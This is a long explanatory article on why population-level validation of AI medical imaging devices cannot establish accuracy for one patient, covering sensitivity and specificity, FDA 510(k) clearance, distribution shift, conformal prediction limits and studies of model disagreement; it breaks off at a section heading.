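# AI medical imaging devices: why validation on a population does not establish performance for one patient

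## What the devices do and how they are validated

An AI medical imaging device is software that analyses a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram, and returns a suspected finding, a diagnosis, a measurement or an estimate of risk. Most current devices use neural networks, programs that learn from example images rather than following rules written by a programmer. The manufacturer measures the finished device's accuracy on a validation set, a collection of images labelled with the correct answers. Developers often call this collection the test set and use "validation set" for the images used to tune an unfinished model, as *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) does.

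A 60-year-old woman with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray, and a device that detects lung nodules (small round shadows, some of them early cancers) returns "no finding". Her doctor wants to know whether the device missed a nodule. The device's documentation gives a sensitivity of 90%, which means the device flagged nine in ten of the patients in the validation set who had a nodule. That calculation starts from patients known to have a nodule, while the doctor starts from the device's output and has to infer whether there is one. The figure is also calculated from many other patients' images.

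### From image to finding

The software represents a greyscale image of 500 by 500 pixels as a grid of 250,000 numbers. In a convolutional neural network, a common design for images, much smaller grids called kernels slide across the image and extract simple features such as edges and textures, which later layers combine into larger structures. The values in the kernels are among the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A device may have hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, according to *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a paper from the policy think tank Paragon Health Institute.

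Training sets those parameters. Each training image has a label that gives the correct answer. An algorithm measures the difference between the network's output and the label as a number called the loss. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, calculating how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The developer repeats this process over all the training images, usually many times.

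Training produces parameters that fit the training images, and it uses no other images. A network can fit its training images too closely (overfitting), or fit a feature that happens to accompany the disease. Kooi gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. If 80% of the training X-rays with a pneumothorax also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, the network may end up detecting the tube. The manufacturer therefore has to measure generalization, which is the device's accuracy on images that were not used in its development.

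For each new image, the network produces a score, typically between 0 and 1. The manufacturer chooses a threshold, such as 0.40, and the device reports a finding when the score is above it. Scores of 0.39 and 0.02 are both reported as "no finding", so a doctor who sees only the reported result cannot tell whether the score was just below the threshold or far below it. Lowering the threshold detects more nodules but also produces more false alarms.

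### The basic measures

Suppose the validation set holds 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a nodule.

| | Nodule | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device reports a finding | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Device reports no finding | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the device flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Each is calculated from one column of the table. The doctor's question concerns the second row, where 10 of the 730 patients with "no finding" had a nodule, or about 1.4%. That figure is much closer to what she wants to know than the 90%, but it is also an average, and it holds only where nodules are as common as in this set.

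The 90% also has sampling error because it is based on only 100 patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%. Such intervals are the normal way to state the uncertainty of an accuracy estimate, as Chen, Lu and Simonetti, three statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explain in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023). A larger validation set would give a more precise estimate of the average, but the differences between patients would not change.

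The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Calculating it requires no threshold. Suppose two patients with nodules score 0.7 and 0.5, and three patients without nodules score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with a nodule scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUC depends only on how the scores rank, it stays at 0.83 if all five scores are halved. But at a threshold of 0.40, the device caught both nodules before the change and misses both after it. A device can therefore have a high AUC at a new hospital even if its threshold no longer works there.

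To check calibration, an analyst treats the scores as probabilities, groups patients with similar scores, and compares those scores with the share of the group who turn out to have the disease. Among patients who score near 0.2, for example, about 20% should have a nodule. The scores can match the rate of disease in a group even when the risk differs widely among its members.

Many devices begin with a quality check that rejects blurred or otherwise poor images. Chen and colleagues caution that these images are left out of the results, though some may simply be difficult ones. If a device rejects 10 of the 100 X-rays with nodules and flags 81 of the other 90, its sensitivity on the images it accepted is 90%. Chen and colleagues recommend also calculating the worst case, which counts every rejected image as an error and gives a sensitivity of 81% in this example.

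### Internal, external and prospective validation

The same measures can come from very different studies. In internal validation, developers estimate accuracy from the data they trained on, for instance by repeatedly training on one part and testing on the rest. Chen and colleagues regard this as only a starting point, because the data have already shaped the model in many ways and the estimate tends to be too high. Randomly splitting one hospital's archive into training and validation images has a similar weakness. Even if no patient appears in both sets, the images come from the same hospital, with the same scanners, protocols and habits, so the validation set lacks the variation the device will encounter elsewhere.

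External validation tests the finished device on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, ideally from several health systems in different places. This gives a more realistic estimate of average performance, but a hospital that took no part still has to judge how closely its own patients and equipment resemble those in the study.

Validation studies usually use stored images. In a prospective study, investigators fix the protocol before collecting images from patients as they arrive, in the setting where doctors will use the device. These include poor-quality images and unusual patients that a curated archive may leave out. When this is not feasible, Chen and colleagues accept a compromise in which investigators sample an existing archive using a plan they fixed before seeing the data. In either design, the manufacturer locks the software beforehand, and the people who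 interpret its outputs do not know the correct answers.

### The 510(k) route

In the United States, most AI imaging devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification to the FDA. The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both devices must be intended for the same purpose. Their technology can differ, provided that the differences do not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. A device without a predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low to moderate, and later devices can then cite it as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which typically requires clinical evidence of their own. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that the 510(k) route accounted for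 1,376 of 1,430 AI device authorizations, or 96.2%, by the end of 2025.

The FDA's list has since grown to 1,614 entries as of the update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by IntuitionLabs, an advisory firm to the life sciences industry. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of them, with 1,094 of 1,430 authorizations to the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and 135 of the 181 decisions that IntuitionLabs counts for the first half of 2026. These are counts of authorizations, so an old product can appear again when a new version is authorized. The FDA has also cautioned that the list is not exhaustive.

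A manufacturer that claims equivalence to a predicate must still test its device. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, over several years, the agency had put every submission for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing. So the review does catch weak studies, but clearance establishes only that a device is equivalent to something already on the market, "not that using it makes patients better off", as Ordóñez, a researcher who has studied the evidence behind cleared devices, says in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

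*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The searches covered a trial registry and published papers, so the count excludes manufacturers' unpublished tests. A device without a trial may still be accurate, but doctors will find no public prospective evidence for most devices.

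### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the mix of images or patients used to develop a device and the mix it is used on. Different causes of shift affect the measures above in different ways.

Acquisition shift comes from differences in scanners, settings, image processing or technique. CT scanners build images with a reconstruction kernel, a filter that partly controls sharpness and is unrelated to the kernels in a neural network. Vendors use different filters, and radiologists choose among them depending on what they want to see, so the same lungs can look sharper or softer. Kooi describes a nodule detector whose accuracy varied with sharpness. Its developers added artificially sharpened and blurred copies to the training images.

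In a population shift, the patients or their diseases differ from those in the training data. A hospital in an area where many people smoke may see more of the nodule types associated with smoking than a device's training data contained, even if it uses the same scanners.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, without a change in how diseased and healthy images look. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the probability that a given result is correct changes. Suppose a device has the 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity shown in the table. At a specialist clinic where half of the patients have a nodule, 11% of its "no finding" results are wrong, compared with 1.4% in the validation set. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have a nodule, only about one "no finding" result in 800 is wrong, but about 96% of flagged patients have no nodule. Prevalence shift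 also makes calibration worse. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, so the scores are too high where the disease is rare. Chen and colleagues describe a correction that uses Bayes' theorem to rescale the scores to the real prevalence.

Labelling shift is a difference in the rule used to decide the correct answer. One hospital may record a nodule whenever the radiologist's report mentions one, while another records it only after a CT scan confirms it. The same X-ray can then have opposite labels, so the device's measured accuracy differs between the hospitals even though its output is identical.

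In practice, several shifts occur together. Kooi imagines one site with only Siemens scanners and many smokers, and another with only Philips scanners and fewer smokers. If a device does worse at the Siemens site, the site averages cannot show whether the scanner or the type of nodule is the cause.

### The average, the hospital and the patient

There are three separate questions about a device: whether it works on average, whether it works at a given hospital, and whether it is right about a given patient. A well-run external validation largely answers the first, for patients and equipment like those in the study.

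A device's overall sensitivity in a validation study may not hold at a particular hospital. In another of Kooi's examples, 90% of the validation images come from one manufacturer's scanners, on which the device has a sensitivity of 100%, and 10% come from another's, on which it has a sensitivity of 50%. The overall sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the opposite mix of scanners, it would be 55% (the tutorial gives 54%, an arithmetic error). A hospital can measure the device's sensitivity on its own scanners by running it on enough of its own images with known answers. Before buying, it can at least ask the vendor, as Ordóñez suggests, whether the validation population resembles its own patients.

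If the X-ray of the woman with the cough came from the second manufacturer's scanner, the 50% sensitivity is more relevant to her than the 95%, but it is still an average over everyone with a nodule whose X-ray came from such a scanner. Her doctor also cannot simply check whether the output is correct. Harrison.ai had argued in its petition that because radiologists see the images themselves, they readily detect changes in a device that affect its safety. According to Carey, the FDA replied that an individual patient's true disease state may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

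Coleman calls this kind of doubt "generalization uncertainty" in his May 2026 paper. He formally defines it as doubt about a device's ability to produce accurate outputs from real-world data, which fits the hospital's question equally well, but he argues mostly about the single patient. He objects that certifying a device for the whole population does not establish how reliable it is on one person's image, and he doubts that a demographic summary of the training data solves this problem. He proposes software that would compare the patient's image with the development images. The paper is a policy proposal and reports no experiments, so the case for worrying about the individual patient needs other evidence.

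## What theory says about inferring one patient's result from an average

Part of that case can be shown with arithmetic alone. Suppose a validation study of the device that read the woman's X-ray includes 1,000 patients with lung cancer. In 950 of them, the chest looks ordinary apart from the cancer, and the device's sensitivity is 93%. The other 50 have visibly atypical images, perhaps because of old surgery or a severely curved spine, and the device's sensitivity for them is 33%. The overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33%, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%.

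That interval reflects only sampling error. With 100,000 cancers it would narrow to between 89.8% and 90.2%, but the device would still detect 93% of cancers on typical images and 33% on atypical ones. Both rates are outside the original interval and the narrower one.

A larger study does help if the investigators analyze the two kinds of image separately. With 50 atypical cancers, the interval around the 33% runs from roughly 21% to 47%, and with 5,000 it would run from about 32% to 34%. But the investigators have to know which feature to separate the images by, and they can't identify it from the 90% average, because very different patterns of error can produce that average. The device might detect 90% of cancers on every kind of image, or it might miss every cancer in a group that makes up 10% of the total and detect all the rest. A 90% average rules out complete failure only in groups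 that make up more than 10% of the cancers.

### The reference class problem

The woman with the cough belongs to many groups at once. Suppose the device detects 90% of all cancers, 92% of cancers in women, 88% in people over 55, 33% on atypical images, and 50% on atypical images from one model of scanner. These figures can all be correct, and if she is over 55 and has an atypical image from that scanner, they all apply to her. The device's accuracy for her therefore has no single value until someone chooses which of her features define the group.

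A person belongs to an infinite number of subgroups, and the risk changes with the characteristics a modeller chooses to include. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude from it that truly individual risks do not exist, in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*.

Narrowing the group makes its members more like the woman, but leaves fewer of them. If only four of the 50 atypical cancers came from her model of scanner and the device detected two of them, the 50% detection rate has an interval of roughly 15% to 85%. If the doctor matches every detail of her image, the group contains only her, and nobody knows yet whether she has cancer.

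The device's output on her image is still either right or wrong, because she either has a cancer or does not, and a CT scan or a biopsy might show which. The locked software returns the same score every time it processes the same image, so a figure such as 33% describes a group of patients, or how much the doctor knows, rather than randomness in the device.

Two patients could have practically identical X-rays although one of them has a cancer hidden behind the heart. Even the best possible device would be wrong about one of them. Barreñada and colleagues use the standard term aleatoric uncertainty for the doubt that remains after the modeller has done everything right. When the image does not determine the diagnosis, the patient's probability of cancer given the image is the share with cancer among all patients who would produce that image. A guarantee for one patient would have to concern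 a probability of this kind.

### Conformal prediction

Statisticians have studied such guarantees mainly through conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes its simplest version, which could work as follows for a yes/no diagnosis and a 90% guarantee.

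1. The developer sets aside labelled images that the network did not train on, say 99 of them. These are the calibration images.
2. For each one, the developer calculates how badly the true answer fits the network's output. A simple measure of misfit is 1 minus the score that the network gave to the true answer.
3. The developer sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the position in the list is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
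4. For a new image, the software returns every answer whose misfit is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.70. If the network gives the woman's X-ray a score of 0.20 for cancer, "cancer" has a misfit of 0.80 and "no cancer" a misfit of 0.20, so the software returns only "no cancer". At a score of 0.45, the misfits are 0.55 and 0.45, so it returns both answers, which a doctor would read as undecided.

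The guarantee comes from ranking the misfit of the woman's true answer among those of the 99 calibration patients. If she comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires exchangeability, which means that she could just as well have been any one of the calibration patients. The guarantee holds for any network. A bad one produces many undecided results, but the true answer still appears in 90% of the sets.

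This is a marginal guarantee, because the 90% is an average over patients. A conditional guarantee would require at least 90% among patients with any given image. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a doctor who tells each patient the range within which a drug will lower their blood pressure. With a 95% marginal guarantee, the doctor could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the statements were right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. In the imaging example, 5% of patients might have atypical images. A method whose sets contain the true answer for 93% of patients with typical images and 33% of patients with atypical ones would then meet a 90% marginal guarantee.

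### An impossibility theorem

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can offer the conditional guarantee without making assumptions about the patients. The theorem, in the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, concerns any method that builds its sets from a finite number of labelled cases, conformal or not. It has these conditions:

- The labelled cases and the new patient are independent draws from the same population.
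- The guarantee has to hold for every population that could exist, however strange the relation between image and disease.
- It has to hold at essentially every image, and not just on average.
- The images vary continuously, so that the chance of meeting exactly the same image twice is zero.

If a method meets a 90% guarantee on these terms, then for any image, each possible answer, right or wrong, has at least a 90% chance of being included in the method's set. This chance is taken over the random draw of the labelled cases and any random step in the method.

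The proof compares the real population with a second one that is identical except that one patient in a million has exactly the woman's image, and all of those patients have cancer. The guarantee must hold in the second population too, so there the method must include "cancer" for her image at least 90% of the time. But a developer who draws 1,000 cases from that population has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing any of the added patients. The developer's data would almost always look the same in both populations, so the method must include "cancer" for her image at least 89.9% of the time in the real population as well. Making the added group rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%. The same argument works for "no cancer".

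For a yes/no diagnosis with a 90% guarantee, the method can leave out "cancer" at most 10% of the time and "no cancer" at most 10% of the time, so it must return both answers at least 80% of the time, on any image. Software that ignored the image could meet the same guarantee. If it chose at random, returning both answers with a probability of 80%, "cancer" alone with 10% and "no cancer" alone with 10%, it would include the true answer 90% of the time for every patient. With a 95% guarantee, the method has to return both answers at least 90% of the time.

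Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method that meets the guarantee in every population is uninformative in all populations where images vary continuously, even well-behaved ones. It cannot give sharp answers in well-behaved populations and reserve "undecided" for strange ones, because there is no way to tell from the data which kind of population they came from.

Digital images are finite in number rather than continuous, because each pixel takes one of a limited number of values. For a finite list of cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a method that achieves the conditional guarantee by calculating a separate cutoff for each case. At 90%, however, each cutoff needs at least nine earlier patients with exactly the same image. With fewer, the method returns every possible answer. A grid of 250,000 pixels allows so many images that an exact repeat practically never happens, so the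 method is of no use to a radiologist.

Without further assumptions, the labelled cases cannot rule out that the woman's image is an exception. The device may still be excellent on her image and on everyone else's, and the theorem does not show otherwise. Doctors make the necessary assumptions all the time, and most are reasonable, for instance that a cancer will look much the same in two people of similar build. Demanding a guarantee with no assumptions is extreme, but confidence about a single patient always rests partly on a judgement that the patient is similar to those in the labelled cases, and that judgement needs its own support.

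### Weaker guarantees and what they cost

Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, which holds in every group above a certain size, without a list of groups drawn up in advance. A crude way to get it is to make the marginal guarantee stricter. If the sets miss the true answer for only 0.5% of all patients, a group that makes up 5% of patients has a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls in that group. So a 99.5% marginal guarantee delivers at least 90% in every group of that size or larger. But the software then returns "undecided" much more often or, when it predicts a number, gives a much wider range. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better than this crude one.

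A developer can do better by choosing groups beforehand, for instance by scanner model and age, and calculating a separate cutoff for each. The guarantee then holds within every group, again with no assumptions about the network. It is also useful to group patients into diseased and healthy, which gives each group its own guarantee, much as sensitivity and specificity measure accuracy separately for each. Using more groups requires more data. Two sexes, five age bands, four scanner models and three grades of image quality make 120 groups, so 1,000 calibration images spread evenly over them leave about eight in each. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine images per group; with fewer, the software would return both answers for every patient. Larger groups avoid this, but the guarantee is still an average within each group. If the developer grouped patients by age and sex, but the errors depended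 on past surgery, the guarantee could hold in every group while the device failed most of the patients who had had surgery.

Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that the probability of disease changes only gradually between similar images. The labelled cases nearest to the woman's image then provide information about her. Barber and colleagues note that the guarantees in this line of research are asymptotic. The error rate approaches the promised level as the number of cases grows without limit, but it may be some way off in any actual study. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful in medical imaging. An early cancer may change a few hundred pixels out of 250,000, so two X-rays can be nearly identical pixel by pixel and have opposite diagnoses. Smoothness becomes plausible only with a measure of similarity that reflects what matters for the disease, and someone has to show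 that the measure does so.

A local guarantee requires 90% coverage on average over patients whose images lie within some distance of the woman's, provided that enough patients do. That is close to what a patient would want, but the number of pixels in an image limits how informative it can be. Barber and colleagues prove that when each case consists of at least 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of labelled cases, a guarantee for all such neighbourhoods is no more informative than the crude method. (The proof applies to guarantees for exchangeable data. For independent draws, they can prove it only when the dimension is much larger.) With 250,000 pixels, the limit applies to any study with fewer than about 125,000 cases. A developer could first compress each image to a few dozen numbers, and the guarantee would then cover neighbours in the compressed form. If the compression removed the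 trace of a small cancer, patients with and without one would count as neighbours.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe localized methods, which give calibration images more weight the closer they are to the new one. These probably help in practice, but the guarantee proven for the basic version still holds only on average across patients. A variant replaces the patient's image with a randomly chosen point near it. Its guarantee of coverage given that point is proven but hard to explain to a patient.

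*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) is a more recent proposal that uses a different kind of average. The method considers the error rate in each of a large collection of neighbourhoods. An ordinary guarantee limits the mean of these rates to 10%. Lee and Ren limit the mean of their squares, or of a higher power k, so that a few very bad neighbourhoods count for more. Suppose the neighbourhoods are the typical and atypical images in the example above, weighted by how common they are. The error rates are 7% and 67%, with a mean of 10%. But the mean of the squares is 0.95 × 0.07² + 0.05 × 0.67², or 0.027, and its square root is about 16%. The software would fail a 10% limit on this square root and would have to return "undecided" more often until it passed.

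With squares and a 10% limit, at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 20% or more. Cubes lower that to an eighth, whereas an ordinary mean would allow half. Lee and Ren's method achieves this exactly, with a finite number of cases and no assumption about the population, so it improves on a marginal guarantee. However, the error rate is still an average over a neighbourhood, and the doctor cannot tell whether the woman's neighbourhood is one with an error rate of 20% or more. Lee and Ren tried the method on simulated data and on a dataset of measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish. How well conformal methods perform on medical images has to be tested by experiment.

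### Reweighting for a different population

All these guarantees assume that the woman comes from the population that supplied the labelled images. If she does not, even the marginal one can fail. Under some conditions an analyst can correct for the difference by reweighting the validation results:

error in use = average over the validation set of w(x) × loss, with w(x) = p_use(x) / p_val(x)

The loss is 1 if the device is wrong about a patient and 0 if it is right. The denominator, p_val(x), measures how common images like x are in the validation set, and the numerator, p_use(x), measures how common they are at the hospital. An image that is four times as common at the hospital as in the validation set therefore counts four times. The formula works because multiplying p_val(x) by the ratio p_use(x)/p_val(x) gives p_use(x). Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same identity to correct conformal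 prediction for distribution shift.

Suppose a hospital performs many chest operations, so 20% of its cancers appear on atypical images, compared with 5% in the validation study. Each atypical cancer in the study then gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, and each typical one a weight of 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. The device misses 7% of typical cancers and 67% of atypical ones, so at this hospital it would miss 0.84 × 0.95 × 7% + 4 × 0.05 × 67%, or 19%, of cancers. The same device would therefore have a sensitivity of 81% at the hospital, compared with 90% in the study.

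In the example, the analyst weighted only patients with cancer. To estimate the error rate over all patients, the analyst must also assume that a given image carries the same probability of disease in both places. Statisticians call a shift that meets this assumption covariate shift. Prevalence shift usually violates it, because an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be cancer where cancer is common. The analyst can then weight patients by diagnosis instead of by image. If 10% of validation patients and 1% of the hospital's patients have a nodule, each patient with a nodule gets a weight of 0.1 and each patient without one gets 1.1. This requires that nodules look the same in both places. If the appearance and frequency of disease both change, the weights depend on the image and the diagnosis together, and an analyst can rarely estimate them.

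The correction also requires knowing the ratio. If there are only two kinds of image, analysts can find it by counting. They cannot count how common each 250,000-pixel image is, so they must estimate the ratio from a summary of the image, and the correction then covers only the differences recorded in the summary.

The formula cannot be used where the validation set has no similar images, because p_val(x) is then zero, the ratio is undefined, and there are no results to reweight. This is likely when a hospital installs a scanner unlike any in the study. The estimate is also unreliable when the set has only a few similar images. If the study had included only five atypical cancers among its 1,000, each would need a weight of 40 to represent the hospital above, and the device's success or failure on any one of them would change the estimated error rate by four percentage points.

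If a study lacks one kind of image, the gap matters far more to a patient with that kind of image than to a hospital. Suppose 5% of a hospital's cancers appear on the missing kind, and the device misses 10% of the rest. The hospital knows its overall miss rate is between 9.5% and 14.5%. For a patient with the missing kind of image, the study can't rule out any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

A single patient is the extreme case of distribution shift, a population in which every image is hers. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a conditional guarantee would automatically hold under every covariate shift, which helps explain why it is so hard to get. Reweighting can turn an average for one population into an average for another when the two overlap, but it cannot do this for a single patient because the validation set does not contain her image.

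### The objection that all tests rest on averages

A sceptic may reply that medicine already uses blood tests, biopsies and human radiologists, whose error rates were also measured on groups. Barreñada and colleagues make a careful version of this argument for clinical risk models. They found that ovarian cancer models with similar overall performance often disagreed about the same patient, but they still hold that benefit at the population level is enough to justify a decision strategy that uses a model. Two models can be equally useful overall even if only one of them recommends treating a given patient.

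This is sound as an argument about policy. Suppose radiologists detect 80% of cancers working alone and 90% with the device, with no increase in false alarms. A hospital that uses the device then finds 100 more of every 1,000 cancers. That gain does not depend on which patients the remaining errors affect or on whether anyone can predict those errors. A patient who knows nothing about her own image should also prefer a hospital that uses the device. So Coleman's objection to certification for a whole population is correct, but it is not by itself a reason to keep a device out of use.

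However, the argument depends on evidence that the model helps the population, and few cleared devices have such evidence publicly available. Good sensitivity in a validation study is weaker evidence of benefit than fewer deaths or earlier treatment.

A policy that helps on average also may not be the best one available. Suppose that on atypical images a radiologist who ignores the device detects 60% of cancers, and one who relies on it detects 33%. If the hospital uses the device only on typical images, it detects 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 91% of cancers. That is 13 or 14 more of every 1,000 cancers than if it uses the device on everyone. To find this better policy, the hospital has to compare results on typical and atypical images separately, so differences between patients matter even to someone who cares only about the total number of cancers detected.

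The comparison with other tests is also imperfect, because the developer of a neural network often does not know in advance which features of an image lead to errors. The people who run many older tests know some of the ways a single result goes wrong. For example, damaged red blood cells leak potassium, so a laboratory checks for damaged cells before it trusts a high potassium reading. This difference is one of degree, and it narrows as investigators learn where a device fails.

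The objection doesn't settle what a doctor should believe about one output. Barreñada and colleagues accept this. They want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss risks with patients, and they want AI to inform decisions without dictating them. If specificity is the same for typical and atypical images, the earlier table's prevalence of 10% and specificity of 80% again give a 1.4% chance of cancer after a "no finding" result over all patients. The chance is about 1% if the woman's image is typical and about 8.5% if it is atypical. A doctor who orders a CT scan whenever the risk exceeds 5% would order one if she knew the image was atypical, but not if she relied on the overall figure.

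## Controlled experiments that hold the patient fixed

Experiments can test whether the accuracy of real models varies this much between patients. An experimenter can isolate the cause of an error, which an ordinary validation study cannot do, by keeping the patients fixed and changing one other thing. The experimenter can run the same patients' data through many models, any of which a developer might have sold, or give one locked model different versions of each patient's image, for example at two levels of sharpness. The experimenter then counts the patients whose result changes. Each patient's disease stays the same, so when a yes/no result changes, one of the two answers is wrong.

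### One group of women and 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they found that ovarian cancer models disagreed about the same patient. They set aside 100 women operated on for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, and had every model estimate each woman's probability of cancer. The models used six measurements: age, the blood marker CA125, and four features a doctor reads from an ultrasound image, such as the tumour's diameter.

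The researchers then varied choices that any developer has to make. They tried 33 modelling approaches, using either logistic regression (a standard statistical formula) or one of two methods built from decision trees. They combined these with six ways of defining tumour size and handling missing blood results, and with training patients from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. That makes 594 combinations. Training each one on 100 random samples of patients gave 59,400 models, and the researchers repeated the exercise at three sample sizes, the smallest and largest of which were:

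| Training patients | What varied | Mean AUC | Mean 95% range of one woman's risk | Models against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Random sample only | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 400 | Everything | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| 10,000 | Random sample only | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 10,000 | Everything | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

The 95% range is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman, averaged over the 100 women. The last column gives the average share of models that would have led to the opposite decision from the majority, assuming that a doctor acts on any risk of 10% or more, a common threshold for these tumours.

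With 10,000 training patients, it hardly mattered which patients were in the sample. The other choices still changed a typical woman's estimate by up to 39 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 44%, and one woman's estimates covered nearly the whole scale. A confidence interval from a single model does not include any of that extra variation.

Some of this disagreement has ordinary causes. The AUC averaged 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were worse than using no model by the researchers' own measure of clinical benefit. A careful buyer would have rejected those models. Cancer was also about twice as common in the Rome patients as in the Malmö patients, so a model trained in Rome will tend to estimate higher risks. Recalibration could remove part of that difference. The 0.04 figure applies to logistic regression. For random forests, one of the tree methods,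 sampling alone still produced a range of 0.17 with 10,000 training patients.

The large training sets were also synthetic. The researchers had only about 1,000 real patients from each hospital, so they used software to generate artificial patients with similar characteristics. When they trained on samples of 400 real patients, the full range was again 0.46, and 11% of models disagreed with the majority. More importantly for imaging, the models analyzed a few measurements that a doctor had taken from each ultrasound scan, not the scan itself, so the experiment does not show how much networks that work directly from pixels would disagree.

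### Underspecification

Image networks also vary because training starts from random parameter values, and different starting values lead to different finished networks. D'Amour and colleagues examined the consequences in *Underspecification presents challenges for credibility in modern machine learning* (2022). *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) describes underspecification as the fact that models with similar validation scores may behave differently on unseen data.

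Kooi's chest tube example shows how this could happen. Suppose two networks each detect 80% of the collapsed lungs in a validation set, one by finding the tube and the other by finding the edge of the lung. The validation results give no reason to prefer either. In an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet, the first network would detect none of the collapsed lungs and the second might still detect 80%.

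Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much predictions varied on real images without any distribution shift. They used five public datasets, including chest X-rays, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound, and four network designs. For each combination of dataset and design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer, then compared the 50 predictions for each test image.

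An image counted as unstable if the 50 networks did not all agree. With one design, the share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for blood cell images to 50% for breast ultrasound images, but the ultrasound dataset had only 546 training images and 156 test images. An image counted as unstable even if only one network differed from the rest, so the 50% does not mean that the networks split evenly on half of the images.

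In the main experiment, standard confidence intervals separated almost none of the networks from the best one in their group, partly because the intervals were wide. In breast ultrasound, the accuracy of networks with the same design differed by up to 16%, and the test set was still too small to rule out chance. A stricter test that compares two networks image by image did find differences. For one design on abdominal CT, only about 12% of the networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best. So "equally valid" sometimes meant only that the test set was too small to tell the networks apart.

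Better accuracy generally brought more agreement among the networks. On retinal scans, a larger version of one design raised mean accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of stable images rose by about ten percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate (82.8% compared with 83.0%), yet the level of agreement changed for 13% of the test cases. A manufacturer that replaces a network with another of the same average accuracy may therefore change which patients get unreliable results. On some images all 50 networks gave the same wrong answer, so checking for disagreement would miss those errors.

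A locked device always gives the woman with the cough the same result for the same X-ray, but if her image is one of the unstable ones, that result depends partly on a random number the developer used in training. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found a related pattern in simulated data and in GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart attack patients. Repeated training changed individual predictions more in neural networks than in logistic regression, and the decisions that flipped were concentrated near the clinical threshold.

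Sanchez and colleagues calculated how this variation affects claims that one imaging method is better than another. Earlier studies had trained the same network repeatedly and found that its accuracy typically varied with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In a simulation with that much variation, an observed one-point lead of one classification method over another was very likely to be unreliable, however large the test set. With fewer than 300 test images, even a six-point lead was doubtful. The standard deviation of one point comes from datasets of a few hundred images and may be too high for larger ones. The problem affects comparisons of methods more than comparisons of products, because a large enough test set can still show which of two locked devices is more accurate on average.

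### From the detector to the threshold

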